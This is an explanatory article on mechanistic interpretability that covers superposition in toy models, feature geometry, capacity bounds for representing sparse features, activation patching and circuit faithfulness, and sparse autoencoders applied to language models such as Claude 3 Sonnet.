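# Superposition and automatic circuit discovery in transformer models

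## What are neurons, features and circuits in a transformer?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to try to work out what computation it performs. Much of it concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Training, rather than a programmer, determines a transformer's computation by setting its weights, which are a very long list of unlabelled numbers.

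Two ideas guide much of the effort to make sense of those numbers. The first, superposition, is that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by having properties share neurons. The second is that a given behaviour comes from a fairly small part of the network, called a circuit, which researchers can isolate by hand or with a search algorithm. Superposition can make a circuit hard to read, because each of its neurons may carry several unrelated properties.

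### One token's path through the network

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. After the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences of this form. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

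For the last token of the prompt, "to", the model looks up a vector, called the token's embedding, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum that every layer reads from and adds its own output to, and that does no processing itself. Each position in the prompt has its own stream, with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one.

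A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For the position of "to", each head computes a set of positive weights, adding up to one, over that position and all earlier ones. A weight is large where a "query" vector computed at "to" matches a "key" vector computed at the other position. Write x₁, …, xₖ for the residual streams at the k positions up to and including "to", and a₁, …, aₖ for the weights. The head adds this to the stream at "to":

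O(a₁Vx₁ + a₂Vx₂ + … + aₖVxₖ)

Here V and O are matrices fixed by training. V determines what the head reads from a position, and O determines how it writes the result. A head that puts nearly all its weight on "Mary" therefore carries information about that token to the end of the sentence. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

The other part of the layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a vector that is typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry separately and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the stream. The simplest common activation function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

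After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at "to" into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines the relative odds of the two tokens, so it is a convenient measure of performance. Across 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name. A difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

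### Neurons, features and directions

The numbers at one place in the network, on one input, form an activation vector. A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector, and in a transformer the word usually means one hidden unit of an MLP. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves the word for coordinates that the architecture singles out. MLP hidden units qualify because the activation function acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such coordinates. One could rotate it and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behavior, so we have no particular reason to expect its 57th coordinate, for example, to mean anything.

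A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this name has already appeared". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in a layer's activations. With n features and a layer of width m, the assumption is that the activation vector h is roughly a weighted sum:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Each wᵢ is a fixed vector of m numbers that gives the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present in the current input. The values fᵢ may depend on the text in a complicated way; only the step from these values to the activation vector is linear. A standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

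This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and most methods in this field rely on it. One argument for it is that a transformer consists largely of matrix multiplications, so a later layer can easily detect a property that lies along a direction. The evidence is mixed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) weighs both sides, including cases where a property lies along a curved surface. It concludes that the strong claim, that every feature is a clean direction, is almost certainly false for transformer language models. Many interpretable features are still close to linear over a useful range.

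There is also some doubt about what the hypothesis asserts. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), such a claim is well defined only for a specific model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. A phrase like "the model has a direction for French" is best read as shorthand for a claim about one layer of one model on one dataset.

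### Polysemantic neurons

Interpreting a network would be much easier if every feature had its own neuron, but only some do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to dog heads. They also discussed a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite it contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between layers harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

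It is tempting to treat polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition, but two features and two neurons are enough to show that they are not. Put feature 1 on the first neuron's axis and feature 2 on the second's. Each neuron then reports one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, which gives w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). The activations become:

neuron 1 = 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂
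neuron 2 = 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂

Both neurons now respond to both features, but w₁ and w₂ are still at right angles, so the dot product of the activation vector with w₁ is exactly f₁, whatever the value of f₂. No information is lost, and rotating back restores one feature per neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to explain why they define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. Their definition requires that the directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover the feature values to a stated accuracy.

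If a third feature is added to the same plane, some features must overlap, because a plane can contain at most two directions at right angles. Suppose w₃ = (0, 1). When only feature 3 is active, at strength 1, the dot product with w₁ is 0.71, even though feature 1 is absent. This error is called interference, and rotating the directions can't remove it. A network can tolerate interference when few features are active at once.

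### Circuits as subgraphs

A network's computation forms a graph. The nodes are the quantities the network computes, and the edges are the connections through which one quantity affects another. A circuit is a subgraph that carries out a given behaviour. The *Zoom In* essay introduced this use of the term. In that essay, the nodes are features (single neurons or directions), and each edge carries the weight between two features in adjacent layers.

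The curve detectors in InceptionV1 were its simplest case. They respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, and the network builds them mostly from cruder curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The connection from an early curve detector to a later one is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. The positive weights trace out the curve when the two detectors prefer the same orientation, and the weights along the curve are negative when they prefer opposite orientations. Olah and colleagues then set the weights of new curve detectors by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm. The new detectors' responses came close to those of the originals, which is stronger evidence than a plausible story about what a neuron responds to.

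Further up the network, a car detector combines wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors, rather than keeping a car neuron. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

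Circuits in transformers are often coarser. For the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads as nodes and found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) likewise describe nodes as typically heads or entire MLPs, and edges as the flow of information between two nodes. Because all layers share the residual stream, an edge can join layers that are far apart.

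### Ablation and activation patching

To test whether a component matters for a behaviour, researchers change its activation and see how the output changes. Ablation replaces the activation with a neutral value, such as zero. But zero is arbitrary, since later layers may rely on the component's usual activation as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, and used the average activation over a set of reference sentences instead. This mean ablation removes information that varies between those sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps what they have in common, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name.

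Activation patching uses a value from a different input. Take two prompts that differ in a single name:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The corrupted prompt changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of the model. The experimenter runs the clean prompt and stores the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt and records the output, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation replaced with its stored clean value. Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 0.7 in the patched run. The patch restored (0.7 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.6 of the difference,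 so the component matters a good deal. Repeating this for every head shows where the relevant information is.

Patching is more controlled than ablation. Ablating a component can break the behaviour for irrelevant reasons, for instance because the component also carried the information that the text is in English. Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts affects which components it finds. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) go through several variants of this sentence in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Changing which of the two people does the giving, as above, picks out components that track who the recipient is. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" picks out components that depend on a name being repeated.

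The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, restoring one is enough to recover the behaviour, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one impairs the behaviour, and restoring only one has no effect.

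### Scoring a circuit

Having proposed a circuit, a researcher can ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. The usual score is faithfulness. Write s for the measure of performance (often a logit difference), C for the circuit, M for the full model and ∅ for the model with every component ablated. In the form that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use, with mean ablation:

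faithfulness = (s(C) − s(∅)) / (s(M) − s(∅))

If the full model scores 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 0.8. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. Wang and colleagues had earlier used a simpler measure, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit keeps. Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87%. The two measures agree only when the fully ablated model scores zero.

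Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the omitted components were, on balance, working against the answer, so it is not a true percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, along with circuits in the model Gemma-2-2b that reach only 0.07 and 0.23. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the score can also shift considerably with small choices in how it is measured.

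Wang and colleagues proposed two further criteria. A circuit is complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task, so that the circuit and the full model still behave alike when an experimenter removes the same components from both. It is minimal if it contains no components irrelevant to the task.

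## How can a layer represent more features than it has neurons?

When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with each other. Whether the extra features are worth the interference depends on how often features are active together and on how later layers use them. Elhage and colleagues worked this out in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training very small networks on artificial data. They defined the features themselves, so they could look up each feature's direction in the weights and see which ones overlapped. In a language model, researchers don't know the features in advance.

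### The toy model

The input is a list of n feature values, f = (f₁, …, fₙ). Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a high S means that few features are active at once. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wf
r = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is wᵢ, the direction of feature i, so h is again a weighted sum of feature directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, takes the dot product of h with each feature direction. The network therefore reads each feature along the same direction it used to write it. The vector b adds a constant, called a bias, to each reading. If the network doesn't represent a feature, the bias can supply the feature's average value as an estimate. If it does, a slightly negative bias removes small amounts of interference. The ReLU then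 sets any negative readings to zero.

Training minimises the average of a weighted squared error:

I₁(f₁ − r₁)² + I₂(f₂ − r₂)² + … + Iₙ(fₙ − rₙ)²

The weight Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, represents how much the feature would help with a real task. A detector for floppy ears, for example, would help a network that classifies dog breeds more than most features would.

Without the ReLU, superposition disappears. The loss of this linear version has two parts, up to scale. Each feature contributes Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)², which is a penalty for failing to represent it, and each ordered pair of features contributes Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)², which is a penalty for overlap. Suppose two equally important features share one dimension, with weights u and v. The loss is then:

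(1 − u²)² + (1 − v²)² + 2u²v² = 1 + (u² + v² − 1)²

This loss can't go below 1, and the network reaches 1 by storing one feature perfectly (u = 1) and dropping the other (v = 0). Sharing can't lower the loss, and it raises the loss if one feature is more important. The same holds in larger linear networks, which keep the m most important features at right angles to each other and drop the rest. Sparsity doesn't change this, because making features rarer shrinks both penalties by the same factor.

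The ReLU reduces the error caused by overlap between feature directions. Suppose only feature i is active, at strength 1. The reading for another feature j should be zero, but before the ReLU it is wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ. If the two directions point away from each other, the dot product is negative and the ReLU removes the error. A negative bias can do the same for a small positive overlap, although it also lowers the reading when feature j is active. Interference therefore causes little error on inputs with one active feature, and when features are sparse, most inputs with any active features have only one.

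### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features are each either 0 or 1 and share a single number. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other. The network stores them in opposite directions, as h = f₁ − f₂, and reads them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h):

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
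| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is wrong only when both features are active. That happens with probability p², and both readings are then off by 1, so the expected total squared error is 2p². The alternative is to store feature 1 perfectly and always read feature 2 as zero, which has an expected error of p. With p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for dropping a feature. (Guessing the dropped feature's average value instead of zero only reduces the 0.05 to 0.0475.) Sharing has a lower expected error than always reading zero whenever p is below one half.

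A linear readout does much worse on the same stored number. Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so h has variance 2p(1 − p), and its covariance with f₁ is p(1 − p). The share of the variance in f₁ that the best linear prediction explains is the squared correlation:

[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

This is one half no matter how rare the features are. At p = 0.05, the best linear prediction of f₁ is 0.05 + h/2. It gives 0.55 when only feature 1 is active and −0.45 when only feature 2 is, but the correct values are 1 and 0. The ReLU readout explains about 95% of the variance. Researchers often test for a feature by fitting a linear readout, called a linear probe, to a layer's activations. Shi and colleagues point out that a low probe score does not show that the feature is absent.

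### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions fit in a plane at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0)
w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two feature vectors is −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the three dot products with h are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which match the original strengths exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the readout has the right two features but at half their strength.

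If all three features are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and h is the zero vector. The network stores the same vector when no feature is active, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours, using the amounts of red, green and blue as the three features. White gets the same vector as black, and a salmon colour (red 1, green 2/3, blue 2/3) gets the same vector as a dark red (red 1/3, green 0, blue 0). If every colour is a mix of at most two of the primaries, the two stored numbers determine the colour.

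### What training produces

Training found these arrangements in toy models. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

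The change from one arrangement to another is abrupt, and the two-feature example shows why. If the features have importances 1 and I, dropping feature 2 gives a loss of Ip, dropping feature 1 gives a loss of p, and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p². Sharing therefore gives the lowest loss when p is below both I/(1 + I) and 1/(1 + I). This threshold is 1/2 if the features are equally important and 1/11 if one is ten times as important as the other. As p falls below the threshold, the best weight for the less important feature jumps from zero to full strength.

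Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They mapped it by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance, and found regions where the second feature was dropped, shared the dimension or had it to itself. For their theoretical map, they compared only these three solutions. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath later did an exact calculation for a version without the bias and found one more region. When both features are important and often active, the network can give them equal weights of the same sign and store something like their sum.

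With many equally important features, the arrangements become surprisingly regular. Elhage and colleagues used 400 features and 30 dimensions, and measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. They define the dimensionality of feature i as:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / [(ŵᵢ · w₁)² + (ŵᵢ · w₂)² + … + (ŵᵢ · wₙ)²]

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The denominator counts how many features, including feature i itself, lie along its direction. In the 120-degree example it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4, so each feature gets 2/3 of a dimension. The trained features clustered around a few such fractions, each matching a geometric shape:

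| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Antipodal pairs were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Several of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the physics problem of how electrons on a sphere would spread out. Larger networks combined small shapes in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions could form a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. Features in different shapes don't interfere with each other, which limits how many errors can add up when one feature is read.

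When features differ, the shapes they form deform gradually, then change abruptly into a different arrangement. In one experiment with five features arranged in a pentagon, making one feature rarer pulled its neighbours towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution became two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature left out. Gradient descent did not move easily between such arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues fitted each two-dimensional network several times and kept the best result.

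What a layer represents also depends on the amount of training data. Elhage and colleagues generated new examples without limit. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on fixed datasets, with 10,000 very sparse features and two dimensions. On small datasets, the feature directions had no clear arrangement, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a polygon with one corner per example. The network had memorised the examples instead of learning the features. On large datasets, it stored five features as a pentagon and mostly did not represent the rest. As dataset size increased between these extremes, error on new data rose before it fell. Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the overall pattern. Jermyn found that two-dimensional networks switched to learning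 features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data.

The exact shapes probably matter less than the trade-off behind them. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure about the geometry, some of which they thought might be specific to their model. Shi and colleagues note that a related toy model with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU model forms small shapes.

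### Correlated features

Unlike the features so far, properties of text are not independent of each other. In the two-feature example, all the error comes from inputs where both features are active. We would therefore expect a network to put two features in opposite directions if they rarely occur together, and to give them separate dimensions if they often do.

Elhage and colleagues found that when two features never occurred together, the networks pointed them in opposite directions. When features always occurred together, the networks put them at right angles if there was room. In one case, two groups of ten features shared ten dimensions. The features within each group were nearly at right angles, so almost all the overlap was between groups. When there was too little room for this, the networks placed correlated features side by side. If the features were also active often enough, the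 networks merged each pair into one direction, which stored their sum and lost the difference between them.

More realistic correlations can make overlap useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of ReLU network on text from Wikipedia. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each input was a list of ones and zeros showing which of these words appeared in a passage.

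The network learned to use related words to help reconstruct each other. "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, so when both are present, the overlap raises the network's output for "Christmas" and makes it more accurate. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but it explained more than half of the word's variance in real passages. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When related words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress most of the false signal.

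This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that correlated features prefer right angles. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the earlier experiments, features in a group switched on together but their strengths varied independently, so each still carried plenty of separate information. In text, a fairly small number of underlying patterns accounts for much of the variation in which words appear, so a network can store those patterns and infer the words from them.

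A very narrow layer encourages this solution. In a small test with twelve features whose correlations form a cycle, the ReLU network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, and mostly switched to antipodal pairs when it had more. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also encourages this solution, because storing the m main patterns in the data needs squared weights that total only m, while giving each of n features a direction of length 1 needs a total of about n.

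The same mechanism may explain two patterns that researchers have seen in language models but that the standard toy model doesn't produce. Related features often cluster together, and the months of the year lie in a circle. Both patterns appeared in Prieto and colleagues' network. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, so the correlations between months form a cycle. A linear readout recovered 98% of the months' variance, even though their directions overlapped.

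A circle does not always indicate superposition. Networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic) also arrange numbers in a circle, even though the data has no correlations, because they compute with sines and cosines. Relying on correlations works less well for unusual combinations, such as Christmas in July, because the context helps less and may be misleading.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

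Some overlap is unavoidable whatever training does. If n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different features add up to at least:

n(n − m) / m

Shi and colleagues prove the bound using the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the matrix of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all one, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because W has only m rows. The sum of their squares is therefore at least n²/m, which it reaches when all m are equal to n/m. That sum is also the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, so subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the dot products between different features. For three features in two dimensions, the bound is 1.5. The 120-degree arrangement meets it exactly, because it has six ordered pairs with a squared dot product of 1/4 each.

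Dividing the minimum by the number of pairs, n(n − 1), gives an average squared overlap of (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). When n is much larger than m, this is close to 1/m, so a typical overlap is at least about 1/√m. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, that is about 0.03, whether the layer represents 100,000 features or a million.

The number of nearly orthogonal directions also grows very quickly with width. Suppose each entry of each direction in m dimensions is 1/√m or −1/√m, chosen by a coin toss. The chance that two such directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). Adding this up over all pairs shows that at least exp(mμ²/4) directions can exist with no overlap above μ. With 4,000 dimensions, the formula gives about 22,000 directions for μ = 0.1 and more than 10¹⁷ for μ = 0.2.

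A layer may not be able to use 10¹⁷ features, because the limit applies to each pair separately and overlaps add up. If ten active features each have an overlap of +0.2 with an inactive eleventh, they produce a reading of 2 for the eleventh.

### How many features can be active at once

The useful measure is therefore how wide a layer must be for a readout to cope with k active features out of n. The answer depends on the readout, and on whether it has to work for every possible set of k features or only for typical ones. Ignoring constant factors:

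| Readout | Must work for | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every input | Between (k²/log k) × log(n/k) and k² log n |
| Linear | Typical inputs | k log n |
| Linear, then bias and ReLU | Every input | Still nearly k² |
| Linear, then bias and ReLU | Typical inputs | k log n |
| Search for the sparsest explanation | Every input | k log(n/k) |

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved the bounds for a linear readout that must work for every input. The sufficient width comes from the coin-toss construction. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, then k overlaps add up to a total error of at most ε. Substituting μ = ε/k into the formula for random directions gives a width proportional to k² log n.

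Garg and colleagues also proved that no other design does much better, even if the network writes a feature along one direction and reads it along another. The dot products between reading and writing directions form an n-by-n matrix whose rank is at most m. If m is too small, a theorem by Noga Alon implies that any large enough subset of features contains a pair that interferes noticeably. By counting such pairs, they showed that some feature must have at least 2k others that interfere with it. At least k of those either all raise its reading or all lower it, so an input that activates them together pushes the error past ε.

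Their result also covers a readout with a bias and a ReLU. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it can't separate inputs that a threshold on a linear readout would confuse. In the two-feature example, the ReLU greatly improved the numerical values, but it wasn't needed to tell whether feature 1 was the active one, since checking whether h is above 1/2 does that just as well.

Typical inputs require much less width than the worst case. Overlaps are around 1/√m in size, and in the worst case k of them have the same sign and add up to k/√m. If the signs are effectively random, the overlaps mostly cancel, and the total is closer to √(k/m). Keeping this total small requires a width proportional to k rather than k², multiplied by a factor of log n to keep all n readings accurate.

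Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for the toy model's own readout when features are either 0 or 1. If the directions are spread evenly enough and each feature is active at random, the readout almost always identifies exactly which features are active, as long as the number active is well below m/log n. If the readout must work for every possible set of active features, the limit falls to about √m. For 50 features in 25 dimensions, where every pair of directions overlaps by 1/7 in absolute value, their formula guarantees recovery of any set of up to three active features, and they also show a set of six that the readout recovers correctly.

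For a purely linear readout, *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that a width of (2k/ε²) × ln(2n/δ) keeps every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, when the directions are random and there is no other noise. With 100,000 features, 20 of them active, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 2,700 dimensions. The random construction that covers every input would need about 88,000 dimensions. These guarantees assume random or evenly spread directions and, at least in part, random activity. A trained network may do better or worse, because its features are correlated and training has adjusted their directions.

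The last row of the table comes from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Its standard method finds the feature vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed h. With suitable directions, this recovers every sparse input exactly, but it requires solving an optimisation problem for each input, which a single layer of a network can't do in one step.

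A layer could hold exponentially many features, as the formulas containing log n suggest, only if k stays fixed as n grows. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature is active with a fixed probability q, adding features also adds active ones. The compressed-sensing limit then allows a number of features proportional to m, at roughly 1/(q ln(1/q)) per dimension, up to a constant factor. This gives about 22 features per dimension if each is active on 1% of inputs, and about 145 at 0.1%. Many features of language are far rarer. Elhage and colleagues guess that their own names, which language models recognise, make up well under one in a million tokens. At one in a million, the formula gives about 72,000 features per dimension.

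## Can the features be recovered from a trained model, and do they show superposition?

In a language model, unlike a toy model, researchers have to estimate the features from the activations. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on the activations of one layer. An SAE reverses the toy model's layout by expanding m activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilding the activations from that list.

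### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each entry in the long list is a latent. For an activation vector h, the encoder computes latent i as:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

The vector eᵢ determines what the latent responds to, and a negative bias cᵢ keeps the latent at zero unless the match is strong enough. The decoder then adds up one fixed direction per latent, plus a constant vector b:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

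The directions dᵢ form the dictionary. The SAE's reconstruction is the same kind of weighted sum as in the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in place of feature strengths. If the SAE works as intended, each dᵢ points in the direction of one of the model's features.

Accurate reconstruction can't guarantee this, because a dictionary with many more than m directions can usually rebuild the same vector in countless ways. Training therefore also penalises activity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average of:

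|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁|d₁| + z₂|d₂| + …)

The factor |dᵢ| prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening their directions. Raising the constant λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. For example, suppose h contains one feature, at strength x, and one latent has exactly the right direction, with length 1. The loss is then (x − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = x − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature at strength 1 gets a latent value of 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 gets no active latent. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input.

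### Claude 3 Sonnet and the size of the dictionary

Early SAEs worked on small models, and it was unclear whether the method would scale. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024. One latent was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, including pictures of it, even though the SAE's training data contained only text. Others responded to sarcasm or errors in code. Changing a latent's value often changed the model's output in ways that fitted the latent's description.

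Many latents never became active. The researchers counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The number of latents in use kept rising with the size of the dictionary and showed no sign of levelling off, so the figure of about 12 million is not a reliable count of the features the layer represents. The choice of dictionary size depended on computing power, as Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of latents grew as a power law with training compute. Rare features may have no latent, and a single feature may take up several. The largest dictionary was also incomplete. All three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35%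 unexplained.

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. With 12 million latents, the average latent is therefore active on less than one token in 39,000, which is easily sparse enough for superposition to help in a toy model. However, the training penalty pushes latents to be rare whether or not the model's own features are. SAEs are also designed on the assumption that superposition occurs, so evidence for it has to come largely from other sources.

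### Neurons that detect phrases together

Some of the most direct evidence comes from individual neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied seven Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used sparse probes, linear classifiers that read at most k neurons. Their targets included 21 compound words such as "social security". A model receives this phrase as two tokens and must represent their combined meaning, which differs from the meanings of "social" and "security" apart.

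Three neurons in the same layer responded to "social security" and mostly not to either word in other phrases. Each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but these phrases mostly differed from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations therefore separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Two-token phrases are well suited to being represented this way because only one can end at a given position, so two such features are never active at once.

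This doesn't quite prove superposition. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for 21 directions at right angles, and rotating those directions would also spread each phrase over several neurons. Superposition is likely because language has far more common phrases than a layer has neurons. The weights also offer some support. An idealised design for detecting many phrases with few dimensions needs neurons with large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the models' MLP layers.

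Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to have a single meaning, such as "this text is in French". Setting one French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the model's loss on French text by 8% on average and had little effect on other text. A feature like this is active on many tokens in a row and alongside many other features, so sharing its neuron would cause frequent interference. The researchers don't call these neurons monosemantic, because an extra meaning that appears once in millions of tokens is very hard to rule out.

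### Superposition and model size

Larger language models predict text better, and the improvement follows a regular curve called a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that superposition explains part of this improvement. They used a toy model much like that of Elhage and colleagues, but their features occurred at different frequencies. They also varied the amount of superposition by adding a term to training that shrinks or grows the weights.

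With almost no superposition, the network stores the m most common features and drops the rest. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, this total falls roughly as 1/m^(α − 1). With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. Squared overlaps between feature directions shrink as 1/m, so the loss also shrinks as 1/m over a wide range of feature frequencies.

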